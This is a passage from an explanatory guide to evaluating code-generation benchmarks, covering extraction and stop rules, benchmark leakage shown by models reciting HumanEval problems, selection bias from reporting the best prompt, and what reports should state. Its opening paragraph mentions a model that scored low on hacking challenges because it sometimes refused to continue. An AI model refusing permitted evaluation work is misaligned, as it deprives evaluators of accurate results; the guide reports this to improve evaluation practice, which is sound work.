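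Some results that don't change are also worth reading, because all the rules may share a fault. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest looking at outputs that hit the token limit and at models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. To cover more outputs, they suggest reading only the beginning and end of some. In their example, a model scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges. Reading the logs showed that it had sometimes refused to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently.

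The published range should include only scores from rules that fit the purpose of the evaluation. If the invented evaluation measures solutions, Model A's range is 61.6% to 66.5%, and the corrected cleaner produces the highest score. The raw score of 20.7% measures something else and should be on a separate line.

This range is not a confidence interval. With 164 problems, the standard error of a score near 66% is about 3.7 percentage points, so Model A's nine-problem lead is weak evidence that it is better. To estimate the uncertainty of such a difference, Fetanat drew 5,000 random samples of the problems with replacement, keeping both models' results on each problem together because a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

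### A case where extraction wasn't the cause

Fetanat's study also shows how rescoring can rule out an explanation. One of its models had received further training with a language model as judge. In a first run, 0.42% of that model's answers were invalid Python. In a second run, which should have used the same model, 66.90% were invalid.

The extraction rule took the last fenced block, which could have been the wrong one. Fetanat tested this on the 53,888 stored answers from the second run by accepting an answer if any of its blocks was valid. The share of valid code rose only from 33.10% to 33.12%, or by about ten answers, so the choice of block did not explain the low rate. Extraction was still essential, since without it, only 0.04% of the responses were valid Python.

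The token limit does not appear to be the cause, since only one of the 36,051 invalid answers looked cut off. Code that stops too early often has an unclosed bracket, but 35,562 of these answers had a surplus or mismatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Before the further training, the model produced 99.60% valid code with the same extraction rule.

The cause is still unknown. The two runs had the same temperature and token limit, but the records of the first run don't include the chat template, the stop settings or a checksum to identify the model files. Fetanat therefore could not tell whether the model or the software around it had changed.

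### What the model writes after the stop

If generation ends at `\ndef`, the harness never collects what the model would have written next. That text is useless for scoring, but it can reveal that the model has memorized the benchmark.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models for benchmark leakage. For HumanEval, they gave each model three worked examples and a problem, disabled stop sequences and the end-of-sequence token, and let it write 1,024 tokens. After answering problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original, "examble". None of this text was in the prompt. HumanEval's usual stop list would have ended generation at the first line of problem 67, leaving only an ordinary answer to problem 66.

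Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if a model reproduced its full prompt and reference solution, ignoring differences in case and spacing. They then recalculated each score with the leaked problems marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.37% | 67.84% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.72% | 82.62% |
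| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.78% | 25.76% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100.00% | 3.66% |

The original scores come from separate runs in which stop sequences and the end-of-sequence token worked normally, so the extra text could not affect them. The leak rates don't measure how often a model would recite the benchmark in normal use, because the test forces it to keep writing past the point where it would normally stop.

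The adjusted scores can understate a model's ability, since it may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. They also depend heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same problems but some different reference solutions, and under the strict rule only 6.1% of them leaked from ERNIE, for an adjusted score of 78.66%. If reproducing the prompt counts as a leak, the leak rate is 98.8% and the adjusted score is 1.22%. The recited text is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the benchmark, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of how well ERNIE can program.

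For base models, an extra run without stopping is therefore worth the cost, even if the evaluator never uses it for scoring.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

Qin and colleagues scored each model with three prompt templates on HumanEval and two on MBPP, and reported its highest score on each benchmark. They argue that base models are sensitive to the prompt and that the maximum better reflects what the models can do. This has some merit, because a low score with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks ability. They also used the same templates for all four models.

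But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If three templates are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The two MBPP templates differ only in the invisible characters that end each line of the example code, so taking the higher score rewards a difference unrelated to programming.

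NAAIMES advises evaluators to choose prompts on one set of problems and report results on another, which typically contains 20% to 30% of the total. For HumanEval that would leave only 33 to 49 problems for reporting, each worth two to three percentage points. It would be better to choose the template on a different benchmark, or to report the score for every template next to the maximum. The same applies to post-processing, because picking the highest-scoring rule for each model also selects for luck.

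### What a report needs to state

Most published results are reported without even basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected AI evaluation results from leaderboards and other public sources. Of 50,461 results, 95.6% were reported without a token limit and 93.9% without a temperature. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. For ordinary benchmarks, the basic settings were only temperature and token limit, so a result could include both without any information about stop sequences or extraction.

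The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. One of its three parts covers analysis and reporting, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

For another team to reproduce a code-generation score, the report should state:

- **Model:** the exact version, the provider or a checksum of the files, and the numerical precision.
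- **Prompt:** the full text, including worked examples, the chat template and any line break at the end.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, other sampling settings and the number of completions per problem.
- **Stopping:** every stop sequence with its line breaks and spaces, whether it applies during or after generation, whether the harness keeps it in the output, and how the harness treats the end-of-sequence token.
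- **Token limit:** the number, whether it includes the prompt and the reasoning, and how many completions reached it.
- **Extraction and truncation:** which code block the harness takes, what it does if it finds none, where it cuts, and which definition it keeps if a name occurs twice.
- **Repairs:** any imports, braces or indentation that the harness adds or changes.
- **Tests:** the benchmark version, the language version, the time limit, and the treatment of empty answers and server errors.
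- **Score:** the formula, and any choice among prompts or rules that the evaluator made after looking at results.

A link to the harness is useful only if it specifies the exact version of the code, since defaults change. The raw outputs are more useful, because other teams can apply their own rules to them. Fetanat published the analysis scripts and summary tables but not the raw outputs, so nobody else can repeat the extraction check.

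### Signs of a fault in a published table

The clearest warning of a fault in the evaluation is a score near zero for a model whose other scores are normal. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* describes one cause. Some of its prompts ask for code inside JSON, a data format that writes a line break as `\n`. If a model writes the backslash twice, the extracted program contains the characters `\n` instead of line breaks and is usually invalid. Without a correction for this, pass rates were close to zero.

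A large gap between similar benchmarks is also suspicious. In Fetanat's study, the original model solved only 12.45% of MBPP problems when the prompts omitted function names, even with 128 attempts per problem, while its combined score implies that it solved about 94% of HumanEval. MBPP is not hard enough to explain that gap. If a model does well in Java and Go but fails almost everything in C++, the cause is more likely to be a missing or extra brace than a total inability to write C++. For a rare language, a lack of training data is a more plausible explanation.

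A difference from other published scores is weaker evidence of a fault. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Readers should compare the settings before suspecting a fault. A score based on one completion per problem should also correspond to a whole number of solved problems.

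False passes are harder to spot because a high score rarely looks like an error. The table can help by also giving the share of completions that are valid code after cleaning, which Fetanat recommends reporting whenever a language model judges the answers. Invalid Python can't run, so if pass@1 is higher than that share, the harness is passing programs it never tested.
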